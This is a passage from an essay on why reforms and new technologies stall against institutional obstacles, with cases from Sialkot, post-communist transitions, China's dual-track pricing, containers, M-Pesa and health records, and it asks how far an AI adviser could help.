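Sialkot, in Pakistan, has a large cluster of firms that make footballs. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, ran two experiments there. They invented a cutting technology that wasted less of the main raw material and gave it to a randomly chosen group of firms. Almost every firm stood to gain from it, but 15 months later surprisingly few were using it.

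Atkin and colleagues propose an explanation based on how the firms paid their staff. The cutters and printers typically earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing from saving material. The new technology also slowed them down, at least at first. If it made a cutter 10 per cent slower for two months, he would lose a fifth of a month's pay, and the owner would keep all the savings.

To test this, they returned to the firms that already had the technology and offered one cutter and one printer at each firm a one-time payment of about a month's earnings. To get it, the worker had to show the owner that he could use the technology. The payment was small for the firm, but it significantly increased adoption. With the invented figures above, it would have covered the cutter's loss five times over.

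J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* also considers whether the slow firms were less capable. It reports no clear relationship between adoption and the ability of employees and managers, the size of the firm or the quality of its footballs. That counts against the idea that cleverer people in the same jobs would have adopted the technology, and probably against the idea that advice from a cleverer machine would have been enough.

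The payment may also have worked by giving the owner information. An owner who doesn't cut footballs has to ask his cutters whether a new method is any good, and a cutter who expects to lose money has a reason to say no. Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, says in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that owners may need to share the benefits of new technologies with workers "to get truthful revelations". A worker who demonstrates the technique in front of the owner can't easily claim that it doesn't work. The offer combined the money with the demonstration, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

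So in Sialkot the owner may not have known that the technology worked because the cutters lacked a motive to use it. An AI adviser that relied on the cutters' reports would have had the same problem as the owner. With cameras over the cutting tables, of the kind Smith imagines for American refineries, it could have measured the waste itself and told the owner what he was losing. He would then have known that the technology worked, but the cutters would still have had to use it.

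### What an adviser would still need

A clever adviser could well have suggested the payment. The researchers arrived at it by asking who would lose from the new technology, a standard question in economics, and a good AI system that knew how the firms paid their cutters would probably ask it too. The problem in Sialkot was the incentive, but nobody had yet worked out how to fix it. This weakens the simple claim that intelligence can't help with incentive problems because it supplies knowledge.

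The adviser could have applied the answer only if the owner had asked for advice, believed it and been willing to pay the workers before he saw the savings. The researchers filled part of that role by offering the money themselves. The cutters would also have had to trust the owner not to lower the piece rate once they had mastered the new method. These requirements are modest in a small firm, because one person collects the savings, sets the wages and can decide quickly.

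The same method gets harder to use as people stand to lose more from the change. When Phnom Penh's water staff could sell one illegal connection for more than four years' salary, a bonus of a month's pay would have changed nothing. The utility needed a director who could dismiss staff and a prime minister who would support the dismissals.

Reform also gets harder when the people who gain can't pay the people who lose. If nurses take over more of doctors' work, the savings go to millions of patients, insurers and taxpayers, whom the American Medical Association doesn't represent. An adviser could estimate what doctors would lose and design a fund to compensate them, but a legislature would have to create the fund, and the doctors' lobby would influence that decision. The manager in Pahlka's example has a different problem. He insists on all 300 security controls because he fears blame, and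 only his superiors can promise not to blame him.

In the Indian mills, knowledge was enough to start a large improvement because the owners already had the motive and the authority, though putting it to use took months of help on the factory floor. The Sialkot firms also needed a bonus of a month's pay for two workers. Neither more information nor a small bonus would have given nurses in the 1960s the right to prescribe, or O'Connor a job as a lawyer. They already had the skill, but the people who made those decisions had reasons to refuse.

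## Reforming one thing at a time or several together

If the medical lobby and the law firms had dropped their opposition, the nurses and O'Connor could have started work at once, and they would have been useful whatever else was wrong with medicine or law. Some other reforms do harm even when everyone agrees to them, because they increase the damage from another fault.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described this problem in their 1956 theory of the second best. An economy does as well as it can only when it meets a long list of conditions, such as prices that match costs. If it can't meet one of them, meeting another may leave people worse off. Nobody can therefore judge a policy change without knowing its context, as Lipsey (2012) writes in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*.

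Hausmann and colleagues illustrate this with tariffs on a component and on the finished product. In an example with invented figures, a bicycle costs $100 abroad, and a $50 tariff lets domestic firms charge up to $150. Making one at home would cost them $160, including $20 for a tariff on imported steel, so they make none. If the government abolishes only the steel tariff, the cost falls to $140 and factories open. The country then uses $140 worth of labour and materials to make a bicycle it could have bought for $100.

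The reforms in this example can safely be made one at a time if the government abolishes the bicycle tariff first. Shoppers can then buy foreign bicycles for $100, so cheaper steel will no longer lead anyone to make bicycles for $140. But a reformer who looks only at steel would not discover this order. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that governments unable to reach the best overall arrangement should, under quite general conditions, still correct whatever they can, but Lipsey rejects this as a general rule.

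### Why step-by-step reform can stall

Sometimes no order of reforms is safe. In the table, a government is considering two reforms, A and B. The middle column shows the total gain to the country if the reforms are complementary, and the last column shows the gain if B is nested behind A.

| Reforms carried out | Complementary reforms | Nested reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | −1 | 0 |
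| B alone | −1 | Impossible |
| Both | +3 | +3, but only with A first |

A government that takes only steps that improve matters will never start on the complementary reforms, because a fair trial of either A or B alone would look like a failure. To gain 3, the country must carry out both together or accept a temporary loss.

Putting up with a loss is a gamble on finishing. If the government starts with A and has a probability p of completing B, its expected gain is

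3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1.

Starting is therefore worthwhile if p is above a quarter. If stopping halfway meant a loss of 9 instead of 1, p would have to be above three quarters.

When reforms are nested, A does no harm by itself, so a patient government can start with it without taking this kind of gamble. Nested reforms do need support that lasts for years, even while there is little to show for it, whereas complementary reforms need a lot of power at one moment. A government that mistakes complementary reforms for nested ones may abandon A because it failed alone. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may use up its support on B before B can work.

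### Finding the constraint that matters most

Few governments can change everything at once, so Hausmann and colleagues ask which change would do the most good. They first ask why people invest too little. Investment may earn low returns, investors may be unable to keep what they earn, or finance may cost too much. Each answer leads to narrower questions, such as whether investors lose their earnings to high taxes or to corruption. The reformer looks for a particular law or practice to change only after answering these questions. In Phnom Penh, they would soon have led a reformer to the rule that put the water utility's income into the city's general funds.

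This method avoids the long lists of reforms that governments often receive, which rest on the assumption that any reform is good and more are better. It also avoids targeting the largest distortion just because it is the largest. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax would add little to growth if firms did not want to invest.

The method works less well on the complementary reforms in the table. Hausmann and colleagues reason that if a reform's direct benefit is large, its side effects are less likely to cancel it out. In the table, A and B each have side effects that outweigh their benefits. An adviser who assessed them separately would recommend neither, and would think to test them together only after suspecting a connection.

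### Learning from each step

When communism collapsed in eastern Europe, most Western advice was to free prices, control budgets and sell state firms as fast as possible. Roland (2003), in *Transition*, contrasts this with a gradual approach influenced by the philosophers Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper. It starts from the premise that nobody understands whole economies well enough to be sure of rebuilding one, so reformers should try a change, see what happens and keep the ability to undo it.

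Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, use a mathematical model to show that gradual reform may be easier to start. As a simpler example, suppose that carrying out reforms A and B together is equally likely to gain the country 3 or lose it 6. Doing both at once, with no way to reverse them, has an expected value of −1.5, so sensible voters would refuse.

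Now suppose the government can try A for a year at a loss of 1, learn from it which outcome lies ahead, and still turn back. Half the time, the country continues and ends up with a net gain of 2. The other half, it turns back after losing 1. The expected value is now +0.5, so the same voters have a reason to agree.

The order of reforms can also build support. Roland recommends starting with those that most people are likely to welcome. If two reforms are complementary, the country can't keep one without the other for long, so people who gained from the first may accept an unpopular second one to avoid losing those gains. Dewatripont and Roland also find that gradual reform may encourage firms to invest sooner, because they gain less by waiting. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that this investment may make the reforms harder to reverse. The option of turning back is therefore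 most valuable early on, before many people depend on the change.

Gradual reform can also save money. In a separate paper, Dewatripont and Roland consider a government that wants workers to leave inefficient firms but doesn't know how easily each could find another job. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, of whom the most employable would leave for $100, the next for $200, and so on up to $10,000. To get everyone to leave with a single offer, the government must pay each worker $10,000, or $1 million in total. If it first offers $5,000, half of them leave for a total of $250,000, and offering the rest $10,000 later brings the total to $750,000. The saving disappears if the first fifty expect the better offer and wait for it.

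### Winners who want no further reform

*Winners Take All* (Hellman 1998) found that the people who lost from reform were not usually the main threat to it after communism. Many political economists had expected them to be, because change would hurt before it helped, and people who had lost jobs or savings would vote the reformers out. These economists therefore advised shielding governments from such voters until the benefits arrived. Yet the countries that reformed most had frequent changes of leader, and Poland had seven prime ministers and three presidents between 1990 and 1997. Voters in six of the more reformed countries threw out reforming governments, but by the end of 1994 only two of the six had reversed any liberalisation, and only slightly.

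The people who delayed reform had more often profited from its early stages. Where a government freed foreign trade but kept domestic energy prices low, managers of state firms could sell subsidised oil and gas abroad at world prices. Some bankers opposed efforts to stabilise the economy because they were making huge profits from disorder in financial markets. Local officials kept new firms out of their regions to protect monopolies that gave them a share of the profits.

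Roland sees an inconsistency in the argument for speed. If reforms are so complementary that a country must do them all at once, a half-reformed country should soon move forward or back rather than get stuck. But the payoff table gives only totals for the country. Suppose that under A alone, a small group of managers gains 4 and everyone else loses 5, for a total of −1. With both reforms, the managers gain 1 and everyone else gains 2. The managers will then oppose adding B, which would reduce their gain from 4 to 1, and oppose repealing A, which would reduce it to 0. The country can stay at −1 for as long as they can block both changes.

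Everyone else could pay the managers 3 to accept B and still be better off, but by accepting B the managers would lose the position that made them worth paying. Moving quickly avoids some of this problem because the managers have less time to get rich and organise.

### China's two prices

China's experience is the best evidence for going step by step. According to Lin, Cai and Li in *The Lessons of China's Transition to a Market Economy*, the government had no detailed blueprint when its reforms began at the end of 1978, and it often proceeded by experiment. It first let families farm for themselves instead of in collectives. This produced large gains, which Roland credits with building support for harder reforms in state industry.

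One of those reforms was to free prices, and doing that halfway can divert supplies to firms that value them less. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Transition to a Market Economy*, analyse a partial reform that lets producers choose their customers and charge private firms any price, but requires them to charge state firms the official price. Suppose the official price of steel is 600 yuan a tonne, and a tonne is worth 1,200 yuan to a state factory and 900 to a private workshop. The workshop can get the steel by offering 700, because the factory can't legally match that offer.

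China's dual-track pricing dealt with this by keeping the old plan and adding a market to it. The gap between the two prices could be large. In 1985, one kind of steel wire had an official price of 610 yuan and a market price of 1,500 to 1,600. With rounded figures, the system would work like this for a steel mill and a factory that had always bought from it:

1. The government keeps the mill's old quota of 100 tonnes and the official price of 600 yuan a tonne.
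2. The mill must deliver those 100 tonnes to the factory before it sells anything elsewhere.
3. The mill may then sell any further steel at the market price of 1,500 yuan. If an extra tonne costs 1,000 yuan to make, it earns 500 on each.
4. The factory, like any private workshop, can buy more than its 100 tonnes if it pays the market price.

If the government had freed the price, the factory would have had to pay 90,000 yuan more for the same steel and would probably have fought the reform. With two tracks, the factory loses nothing and the mill gains on every extra tonne. The quota acts like a fixed payment from the mill to the factory, so it doesn't discourage the mill from producing more. It also matters less as output grows. If the mill started at 100 tonnes and grew by 10 per cent a year, the quota would be about half its output after seven years.

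*Reform without Losers* (Lau, Qian and Roland, 2000) interprets the system as a reform that left no one worse off. The factory kept what it already had, so it did not have to wait for compensation or trust anyone to pay it. But the mill would rather sell its quota for 1,500 yuan too, so the state must be able to make the mill deliver. *Dual track reforms* (Che and Facchini, 2007) shows that trading between the two tracks can cause waste or leave some people worse off where the state's control is incomplete.

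Winding the system down can also create losers. *The Effects of Reforming the Chinese Dual-Track Price System* models a government that raises the official price and cuts the quantity sold at that price. Under fairly mild assumptions, state employees lose and other people gain. So the dual track may only have postponed some of the conflict, though it may be easier to deal with once the country is richer.

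*How Reform Worked in China* (Qian 2002) reports that China's economy grew by about 9 per cent a year for 22 years, and that the number of people in absolute poverty fell from over 250 million to about 50 million. For most of that time China had neither fully freed its prices nor privatised its state firms. Some economists credit China's starting point more than its method of reform, since over 70 per cent of its workers were in farming, where productivity was low. Qian replies that most of the growth came from industry and services. That doesn't fully answer them, because those sectors could hire workers leaving the farms, and the Soviet Union, which was already industrialised, had less scope to do this.

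### Russia and Poland

The former communist countries of Europe and central Asia had a much worse start. Their output fell by an average of about 17 per cent in 1992 alone and was still falling slightly in 1995, according to Hellman's figures. He groups the countries by how far they had freed prices, trade and private business. Poland was among the advanced reformers, and Russia was in the lower of the two intermediate groups. The table gives group averages, with inequality measured by the Gini coefficient, which is higher when income is less equally shared.

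| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57% | 53% |
| Slow | 72% | 30% |

The countries that reformed partway lost more output than those that had hardly reformed, and their incomes became more unequal. Inequality doubled in Russia, where the richest fifth increased their share of income by 20 percentage points. Hellman's argument about early winners predicts this pattern. But countries did not end up in these groups by chance, and he accepts that the link between partial reform and inequality does not prove causation.

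Part of the dispute is over which reforms Russia carried out quickly. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) write in *Privatizing Russia* that in October 1991 the government's priorities were to free prices and control the budget, and politicians were debating whether to privatise before the economy was stable. A year and a half later, they write, privatisation was the country's most successful reform. Boycko worked at the Russian Privatization Center, so they were not neutral. Despite its reputation for radical reform, Poland slowed its sale of large firms considerably after former communists won an election.

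Ten years later, Roland blamed Russia's rapid privatisation for much of what had gone wrong. The government had hurried to make privatisation irreversible, and it succeeded. But the biggest winners, the oligarchs, became powerful enough to block tax reform and stronger law enforcement. A supporter of fast reform could reply that Russia sold its firms quickly but left the other reforms undone, so its failure shows the danger of partial reform. Both sides blame the oligarchs, but they disagree about whether any Russian government could have completed the other reforms in time, or should have waited to sell the firms until it had working courts and tax offices.

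Roland thinks the comparison with Poland is misleading in any case, because Poland could hope to join the European Union. Membership required Western laws and institutions, and a government that reversed its reforms risked being left out. The prospect of joining gave people a reason to put up with the hardship of reform, and firms a reason to believe the changes would last. The Czech Republic's experience supports his point. Managers there also stripped assets from firms after mass privatisation, but its economy recovered along with its neighbours'.

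Qian prefers to compare Russia with China, another large country that had to reform mostly by its own efforts. China's economy was less than half the size of Russia's in 1988 but more than twice its size ten years later. Qian points out that neither country had the rule of law or secure private property, so lacking them can't explain the difference. The comparison supports gradual reform, but it doesn't show that Russia could have copied China. Russia was already industrialised, and its state had lost much of the control over firms that the dual track required.

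### What better intelligence would change

Twenty possible reforms can be combined into 190 pairs and more than a million packages. No team of economists could examine them all, but abundant intelligence could find many of the harmful interactions in advance. This can be simple but tedious work, such as going through a list of tariffs and noticing that a bicycle tariff makes cheap steel harmful.

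Harder cases depend on how people respond. Economists failed to predict the fall in output after governments freed prices, or the power of the mafia. A capable adviser who knew how weakly the law protected owners might well have predicted asset-stripping. But people's decisions to pay taxes or invest often depend on what they expect others to do. Roland notes that this allows many outcomes, and nobody knows in advance which will occur. A better adviser could describe the possible outcomes and still be unable to tell which one people would settle on.

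Good forecasts would reduce the need for trials. In the earlier example, where the two reforms gain 3 or lose 6, trying A for a year was worth 0.5. A perfect forecast would be worth 1.5, because the country would learn the outcome without losing 1 on the trial. Even a forecast that was right 80 per cent of the time would be worth 0.6, slightly more than the trial. But voters would have to believe the forecast, and people who distrust the government, or the company that built the forecasting system, may still want to see A working before they accept B.

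AI could also strengthen the case for doing several reforms together. Hellman observes that even in a comprehensive programme, some reforms take longer than others. A government can free prices overnight but may need years to create banks that can judge whether a borrower will repay. Early winners make their money in that gap. AI could shorten it by assessing loans, auditing accounts and drafting laws, although somebody would still have to enforce court judgments. The managers could also use AI to find the most profitable price differences and hide the proceeds.

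Abundant intelligence would help less with promises to compensate people who lose from a reform. An adviser that could estimate the least each of the 100 workers would accept might reduce the cost of paying them to leave from $1 million towards $505,000. But workers who knew how it made its estimates would have a reason to hide their other job offers. Better estimates also wouldn't make workers trust a government to keep up payments made in instalments.

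Roland describes the same difficulty with subsidies. A government announces that it will no longer rescue failing state firms, but the managers know it will probably give in when thousands of jobs are at stake. A more intelligent government could predict this more accurately and still give in. In central Europe, the prospect of EU membership made such promises easier to believe, because a government that broke them risked losing that prospect. In China, the factory already had its cheap steel and needed no promise of future payment. A clever adviser might have suggested either arrangement, but only the EU could offer membership, and only a state that the steel mill's managers obeyed could get the quota delivered.

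## How four earlier technologies met institutional obstacles

Governments deliberately started the reforms in China and eastern Europe. New technologies also force institutions to change, usually without anyone planning it. This section covers four that became useful while the rules and organisations around them still suited older methods: electric motors in factories, the shipping container, the mobile phone (with the payment service a Kenyan company built on it), and electronic health records in American medicine.

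### Motors in buildings made for steam

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. It turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) explains that the whole network turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and that one broken shaft could stop an entire factory.

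Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower appeared two years later. At first, owners replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, one large motor drove more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. A few put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

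Group motors typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1 per cent of the total. Rearranging the factory was worth far more. Without shafts, owners could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. These manufacturers had chosen to convert and were pleased with the result, so the average factory might have gained less.

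Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery in 1899 and took about two more decades to provide half, although by 1904 most observers expected individual motors to drive nearly all large tools. The share reached nearly 80 per cent in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

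The productivity gains came just as late. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5 per cent a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions.

An owner needed nobody's consent to rebuild a factory, but rebuilding rarely paid while the old one still worked. Suppose an old plant makes a product for $80 in wages, materials and power, and a new one would make it for $65. If the new building and motors add $25 a unit, the total cost is $90, so the owner keeps the old plant. A new company would have to pay for a building either way and might well choose the new design.

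The high price of power also held factories back, and one cause was that town and city governments regulated the early power companies. David and Wright describe how utilities largely escaped this local control, came under state regulation and connected their networks across regions. Investors could then finance large central power stations, and the real price of electricity fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917.

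The labour market also changed, for reasons unrelated to electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. In the example, suppose wages account for $40 of the old plant's costs per unit and $20 of the new plant's. A 60 per cent rise in wages raises the old plant's costs to $104 a unit and the new plant's to $102, so the owner rebuilds. Employers also became choosier and wanted reliable people who could learn one routine after another, and American high schools had begun to produce them in large numbers.

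David and Wright attribute the surge of the 1920s to these two largely independent developments, in power and in labour, coming together. The changes were complementary, but nobody had planned them together. An adviser in 1905 could have designed the ideal factory without foreseeing that Congress would make it profitable by restricting immigration.

### The container on the docks

Before containers, dockworkers loaded sacks, barrels and crates by hand, and a ship often spent two thirds of its productive time in port. Railway companies had experimented with sealed boxes before the Second World War, but they lacked suitable cranes and the unions resisted (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015, *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*). On 26 April 1956 Malcom McLean, who ran a trucking business, sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. Loading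 loose cargo on a ship of that size cost about $5.83 a tonne, while loading McLean's ship cost $0.16 (Taipei Times, 2024).

Containers were cheap to use from the first voyage, but the equipment was expensive to buy. Large ports such as New York and London hesitated to spend much on something so uncertain, so many shipping lines avoided them by using small, little-known ports and installing their own cranes. In January 1959 the first crane built for containers began lifting one every three minutes, making it more than 40 times as productive as a gang of dockworkers. By the early 1960s containers were well established on routes from the American mainland to Puerto Rico, Hawaii and Alaska.

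Shipping lines could switch ports more easily than they could do without dockworkers. *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* compares two American dockworkers' unions (Levinson, 2012). The Pacific coast union agreed in 1960 to accept any new machinery, even if it eliminated jobs. In return, employers offered generous retirement benefits to workers who left and better pay to those who stayed. The Atlantic coast union fought automation and eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours. In New York, a tax on containers was still paying for that income in 2005.

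Employers could afford to compensate dockworkers because the saving was so large. Based on the figures for McLean's first voyage, they could have given dockworkers half the saving and still cut loading costs by almost half. A bargain was also easier to reach because employers collected the saving themselves and dealt with one organised group on each coast.

The Pacific agreement didn't end the conflict. Dockworkers had also checked cargo, planned how to load each ship and repaired equipment. Computers took over some of this work, and warehouses and repair shops moved miles inland. Levinson thinks nobody could have foreseen these changes in 1960, and the union has fought over them ever since. In 2012 a strike by a few hundred clerks in southern California threatened about $1 billion of trade a day.

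International trade also required a standard container. Companies used many designs, so one line's containers might not fit on another's ships, and a crane built for one type might be unable to lift another. McLean had managed without a standard on his own routes, but companies needed one to transfer containers to foreign ships and railways. The International Organization for Standardization agreed on a standard in the mid-1960s, after what Levinson calls years of "arduous negotiations". Regular container services across the Atlantic began in 1966.

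Regulation took longest to change. Separate American rules limited what shipping and trucking companies could charge, as Truckinginfo's *Did you know a trucking entrepreneur invented the modern shipping container?* notes. Congress loosened the controls on trucks and railways in 1980 and those on ocean shipping in 1984. According to Danny Reviews (2015), Levinson argues in *The Box* that manufacturers around the world felt the container's full effects only in the mid-1980s, after thirty years. The sea voyage was often a small part of the cost of moving goods. Bernhofen and colleagues cite a 1964 estimate that it made up only a quarter of the cost of moving a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France.

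Some of these steps depended on earlier ones. Shipping lines had little reason to order bigger ships until faster cranes shortened their time in port. But the Pacific unions and employers made their agreement while engineers were still arguing about box sizes, and neither issue had to be settled before the other.

It is hard to establish how much containers increased trade. Bernhofen and colleagues studied 157 countries from 1962 to 1990 and identified when each first handled containers at a port or railway terminal. They found that fifteen years after two rich countries had both adopted containers, trade between them was about 1,240 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. World trade grew only about sevenfold over the period, so an effect of more than thirteenfold is hard to take at face value. Bernhofen and colleagues themselves urge caution, partly because countries that adopted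 containers early may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Their other method compares goods that fit in containers with goods that don't, among countries that both had container facilities. Rich countries' trade in suitable goods grew 17.4 per cent more than their trade in other goods. Worldwide, the difference was 14.1 per cent and took ten to fifteen years to appear. This method is more credible as a measure of cause and effect, but it would miss any effect that faster ports and better railways had on all goods alike, so the container's total effect could be well above 17 per cent.

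### Fish prices in Kerala

Phones spread much faster through the fish markets of Kerala, a state in southern India. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) describes one morning in January 1997 at 15 beach markets there. Eleven fishermen found no buyers at Badagara and threw their sardines into the sea, while 27 buyers within fifteen kilometres were about to leave without fish. A boat could visit only one market a day because most closed at eight in the morning, and nobody at sea could find out the prices on shore.

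Phone companies began building towers near the coast in 1997, with signals that reached 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea. By 2001 more than 60 per cent of fishing boats had phones, and so did most traders. The standard deviation of prices across neighbouring markets had commonly been 60 to 70 per cent of the average price, and it fell to 15 per cent or less. Fishermen had been wasting 5 to 8 per cent of their catch and now wasted none. Their profits rose by 8 per cent, and consumers paid 4 per cent less.

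Few institutions stood in the way. In some fisheries, a buyer lends a fisherman money on condition that he always sells to that buyer, or local traders punish anyone who deals with outsiders. Jensen points out that better information would not help there unless it weakened these arrangements, but the fishermen in his study reported no such restrictions. They already wanted the best price, and each skipper could change course without asking anybody, so supplying the missing information was enough.

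The Oxford Internet Institute's *Whatever happened to the price of fish?* discusses how representative these findings are. By 2001, perhaps a third of the boats sold outside their home market on a given day, up from almost none. That was apparently enough to even out prices along a coast where markets were about fifteen kilometres apart. Farmers with only one buyer and a bad road would gain less from a phone.

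### Kenya's mobile money and the letter it needed

M-Pesa, the Kenyan payment service, faced more rules. It let people hand cash to an agent, send the value by text message, and have a relative collect cash from another agent in a distant village. Only 19 per cent of Kenyans had bank accounts in 2006, and banks saw little profit in opening rural branches. Nearly 30 per cent had mobile phones. Safaricom, the phone company behind M-Pesa, could therefore bypass the banks, but it still had to satisfy the Central Bank of Kenya.

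The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010) describes how it did so:

1. Safaricom approached the central bank in August 2006. Officials were worried about money laundering, technical failure and whether M-Pesa was a bank, and they asked for more information.
2. In January 2007 the central bank's lawyers concluded that M-Pesa was not banking under Kenyan law. Customers kept control of their money, which sat in a trust account at an ordinary bank. Safaricom couldn't lend it out, and nobody earned interest on it.
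3. The central bank had no clear power over payment services outside banking. It was content at first to say that a future law would cover M-Pesa, but Safaricom wanted more certainty.
4. In February 2007 the acting governor issued a short letter saying that the central bank had no objection, provided that Safaricom protected customers, guarded against money laundering, kept proper records and obeyed existing laws. M-Pesa opened in March.

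A bypass may therefore still need permission, though perhaps from a different body and in a simpler form. The banks could not veto M-Pesa, but the central bank probably could have stopped it, even with uncertain legal powers, because the company did not want to invest without its approval. The central bank had a motive to agree because it wanted more Kenyans to have financial services.

The simpler form mattered because the planned payments law had not even entered the legislative process by the end of 2008. If the central bank had insisted on waiting for the law, M-Pesa would have missed at least its first twenty months or so, in which it attracted about five million customers. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, attributes the service's success to regulators' decision to let it operate as an experiment before formal rules existed. The events fit both this account and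 that of a Kenyan banker, who said in Electronic Payments International's *M-payments service provider* that M-Pesa had used a loophole and "spoke to the regulator nicely".

Banks complained that a phone company was doing their work without their burdens. M-Pesa could use agents to handle cash, but banks could not. In December 2008 the finance minister publicly asked for an audit, but by then M-Pesa had more customers than all the banks combined, and closing it would have angered millions of people. Hellman found that people who gained from early reforms in eastern Europe blocked later ones. The people who gained early from M-Pesa included ordinary users, and there were enough of them to protect it.

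The central bank could also cite a survey in which more than 80 per cent of users were happy, and a technical review that M-Pesa had passed. The review was not fully independent, because the firm that carried it out had developed the software. Nor was the case study, which was produced jointly with the central bank. Safaricom's rival Zain had more difficulty. It applied to start its own service in October 2008 and soon complained of delay and favouritism.

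*The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) estimated what Kenyans gained from M-Pesa. Suri and Jack compared the 2014 living standards of households that had several new agents open within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010 with those of households that had none. They did not compare users with non-users because people who chose M-Pesa might have been better off anyway. Among households headed by women, those with six new agents nearby consumed about 18.5 per cent more per person than those with none.

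From these results, Suri and Jack calculate that mobile money lifted at least 194,000 households out of extreme poverty and led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation. The method assumes that agents did not open where people were about to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack found no sign of this in earlier data, but they lost touch with 35 per cent of the households outside Nairobi over six years. According to MIT News, exactly why M-Pesa raised consumption remains unclear.

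### Electronic records in American medicine

In the United States, software companies were selling electronic health records for years before most doctors wanted them. The doctor who bought a system paid for it and put up with the disruption, while much of the benefit went to insurers and to whichever doctor saw the patient next. In 2009 Congress offered doctors and hospitals extra payments for using approved systems, and it later cut payments to many who did not. These incentives supplied the missing motive, and adoption became nearly universal in well under a decade.

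Exchanging records between hospitals was a separate problem. A hospital that promptly sends a patient's history to a competitor makes it easier for the patient to leave, and a software company has little reason to help its customers switch. Paying hospitals to install systems did not change either incentive. In 2016 Congress passed another law prohibiting companies and hospitals from unreasonably blocking the exchange of records. The two reforms were partly nested, since hospitals had few electronic records to exchange until they had bought the systems, but Congress could have written stronger rules on exchange into the original subsidy.

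Many doctors also complained that the new systems took time away from patients. A medical record has to satisfy insurers, regulators and lawyers as well as the next doctor, and most of their requirements stayed the same when records moved onto computers. Early owners of electric motors had similarly kept the overhead shafts in their factories. Software could make a record easier to find, but a clinic could not reorganize its work around the software while insurers still wanted the same documentation for every visit.

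### What the four cases can establish

| Technology | What stood in the way | How the obstacle gave way | How long it took | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electricity | Old buildings, local control of power companies | Utilities and the labour market changed separately, then owners rebuilt | About 40 years | Manufacturing productivity grew over 5% a year in the 1920s |
| Shipping container | Unions, rival box sizes, control of freight rates | Bypass at first, then compensation, a standard and deregulation | 10 years to cross the Atlantic, about 30 for the full effect | Far cheaper loading and more trade, by a disputed amount |
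| Mobile phones and mobile money | Little in Kerala, banking rules in Kenya | Fishermen acted alone; Safaricom bypassed the banks with a regulator's consent | 4 years in Kerala, under 2 to reach 5 million Kenyans | Less waste in Kerala, less poverty in Kenya |
| Electronic health records | Cost to the buyer, weak motives to share | Subsidies, then a law on exchange | Under 10 years to adopt, longer to exchange | Records nearly everywhere, but complaints about doctors' time |

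Change came fastest where each user could benefit without waiting for others to reorganise. This agrees with Amodei's view of which technologies get stuck, but four hand-picked cases cannot establish how often obstacles give way or how long they usually last. All four technologies eventually spread, whereas nuclear power and supersonic flight would support a gloomier conclusion with equally good evidence.

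Mobile money shows how much the choice of example matters. Suri and Jack report that companies offered 271 mobile money services in 93 countries by the end of 2015, but mobile money accounts outnumbered bank accounts in only 19 markets. Kenya reached that point within about three years of M-Pesa's launch, when M-Pesa had over 9.5 million customers compared with 8.4 million bank accounts in the country, according to CGAP, a partnership that works on financial services for poor people. The count of 271 also leaves out services that had closed and those that regulators never allowed to open. Zain's first attempt in Kenya, in 2007, failed.

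The timing of one technology's effects is an equally poor guide to the timing of the next's. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay, is one of many pieces that apply David's history to AI. David and Wright had already warned against reading too much into such comparisons. They thought the history of electricity showed that it was too early in 1999 to be disappointed in computers, but not that productivity was bound to surge or when it would, because that depended on decisions companies and governments had not yet made.

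### A technology that can redesign the factory

The main objection to these analogies is that AI can already help to plan its own use, which the earlier technologies could not do. People had to design new factories around the electric motor and negotiate with unions over the container, and they took decades to work out what each invention was good for. More capable AI systems might also run companies and make agreements without waiting for people to learn how. If so, the history of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread, and Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow diffusion would lose much of its historical support.

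The objection is persuasive about the time people spent learning. Twenty years passed after the first electric drives before most observers expected individual motors to prevail. A capable adviser in 1883 might have proposed individual motors within weeks, though somebody would still have had to build better motors and test the layout. AI could also shorten some of the later delay. In the earlier example, the owner kept the old plant because the new building and motors would have added $25 to each unit's cost. If AI cut that to $12 by making construction cheaper, the new plant would cost $77 a unit against the old one's $80, and the owner would rebuild without waiting for wages to rise.

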